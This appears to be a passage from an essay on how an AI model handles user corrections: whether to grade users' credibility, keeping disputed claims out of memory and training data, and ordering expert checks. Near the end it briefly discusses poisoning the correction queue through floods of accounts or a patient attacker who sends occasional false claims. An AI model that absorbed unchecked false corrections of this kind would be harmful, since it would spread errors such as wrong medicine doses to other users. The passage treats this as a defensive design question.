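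Users may never find out that an assistant has graded them, so they may be unable to dispute the grade the way a person can argue with a doctor who dismisses them. If the developer also uses grades to decide which corrections to check, users with low grades lose the chance to prove themselves right.

### Limiting the claim instead of grading the person

A middle position avoids most of this by limiting how far an unchecked claim can spread, whoever makes it. When a user objects during a conversation, the assistant would recheck the evidence and say what it finds. Its memory would store the user's preferences and facts about the user's own life. A claim about the rest of the world would affect other people's answers only after its content had been checked. The same rule would apply to the pharmacist and the stranger, so the developer would not need to track the reputation of either.

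Memory makes this question harder. A note that the user prefers tables or has moved to Leeds is harmless. But suppose a parent insists that a child can take twice the usual dose of a medicine, and the assistant stores this. Weeks later it may read the note without any record of the dispute, putting the child at risk rather than the parent who made the claim. Labeling the note "the user says" may not prevent this, because the experiments with distrust warnings suggest that a model may follow a claim it has been instructed to doubt. A more dependable rule is to keep disputed factual claims out of memory, or to store only that there was a disagreement and check the reference again whenever the subject comes up.

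The training rule has to work the same way, so an unchecked correction should stay out of the data rather than go in with a warning. Leaving it out is easier to enforce than any grade because it doesn't depend on how the model uses a label.

The middle position is weakest when there are too many claims to check. Suppose users send 100,000 corrections about medicines in a month, 2% of them are right, and experts have time to check 1,000. Checking a random 1,000 would find about 20 real errors. If 1,000 of the corrections came from pharmacists who were right 30% of the time, checking those first would find about 300. A developer who refused to consider who sent each correction would leave about 280 more errors in place for longer, and some could hurt people.

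The developer can recover part of that loss by using the content of corrections to decide which to check first. A correction that cites new guidance or concerns a dangerous dose can go to the front of the queue, whoever wrote it. The developer could also let pharmacists volunteer to prove their profession, and use this only to set the order of checking. Their corrections would still have to pass the check, and everyone else would remain ungraded. Reserving a couple of hundred checks for randomly chosen corrections would give those from people without credentials a chance to be checked, and would show whether the volunteers were right more often. Using expertise to set the order of checking seems to me better than letting it change the assistant's answer directly.

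Someone could still flood the queue from many accounts. Limiting the number of corrections per account would help, and the developer could do this without judging whether the sender is honest. The developer needs to know which account sent a correction while it waits to be checked, but could delete that record afterward, since an accepted correction would then be supported by the check rather than by trust in the sender. Deleting the record would make it harder to spot a patient attacker who sends a few false corrections a month, or a checker who habitually approves one person's mistakes.
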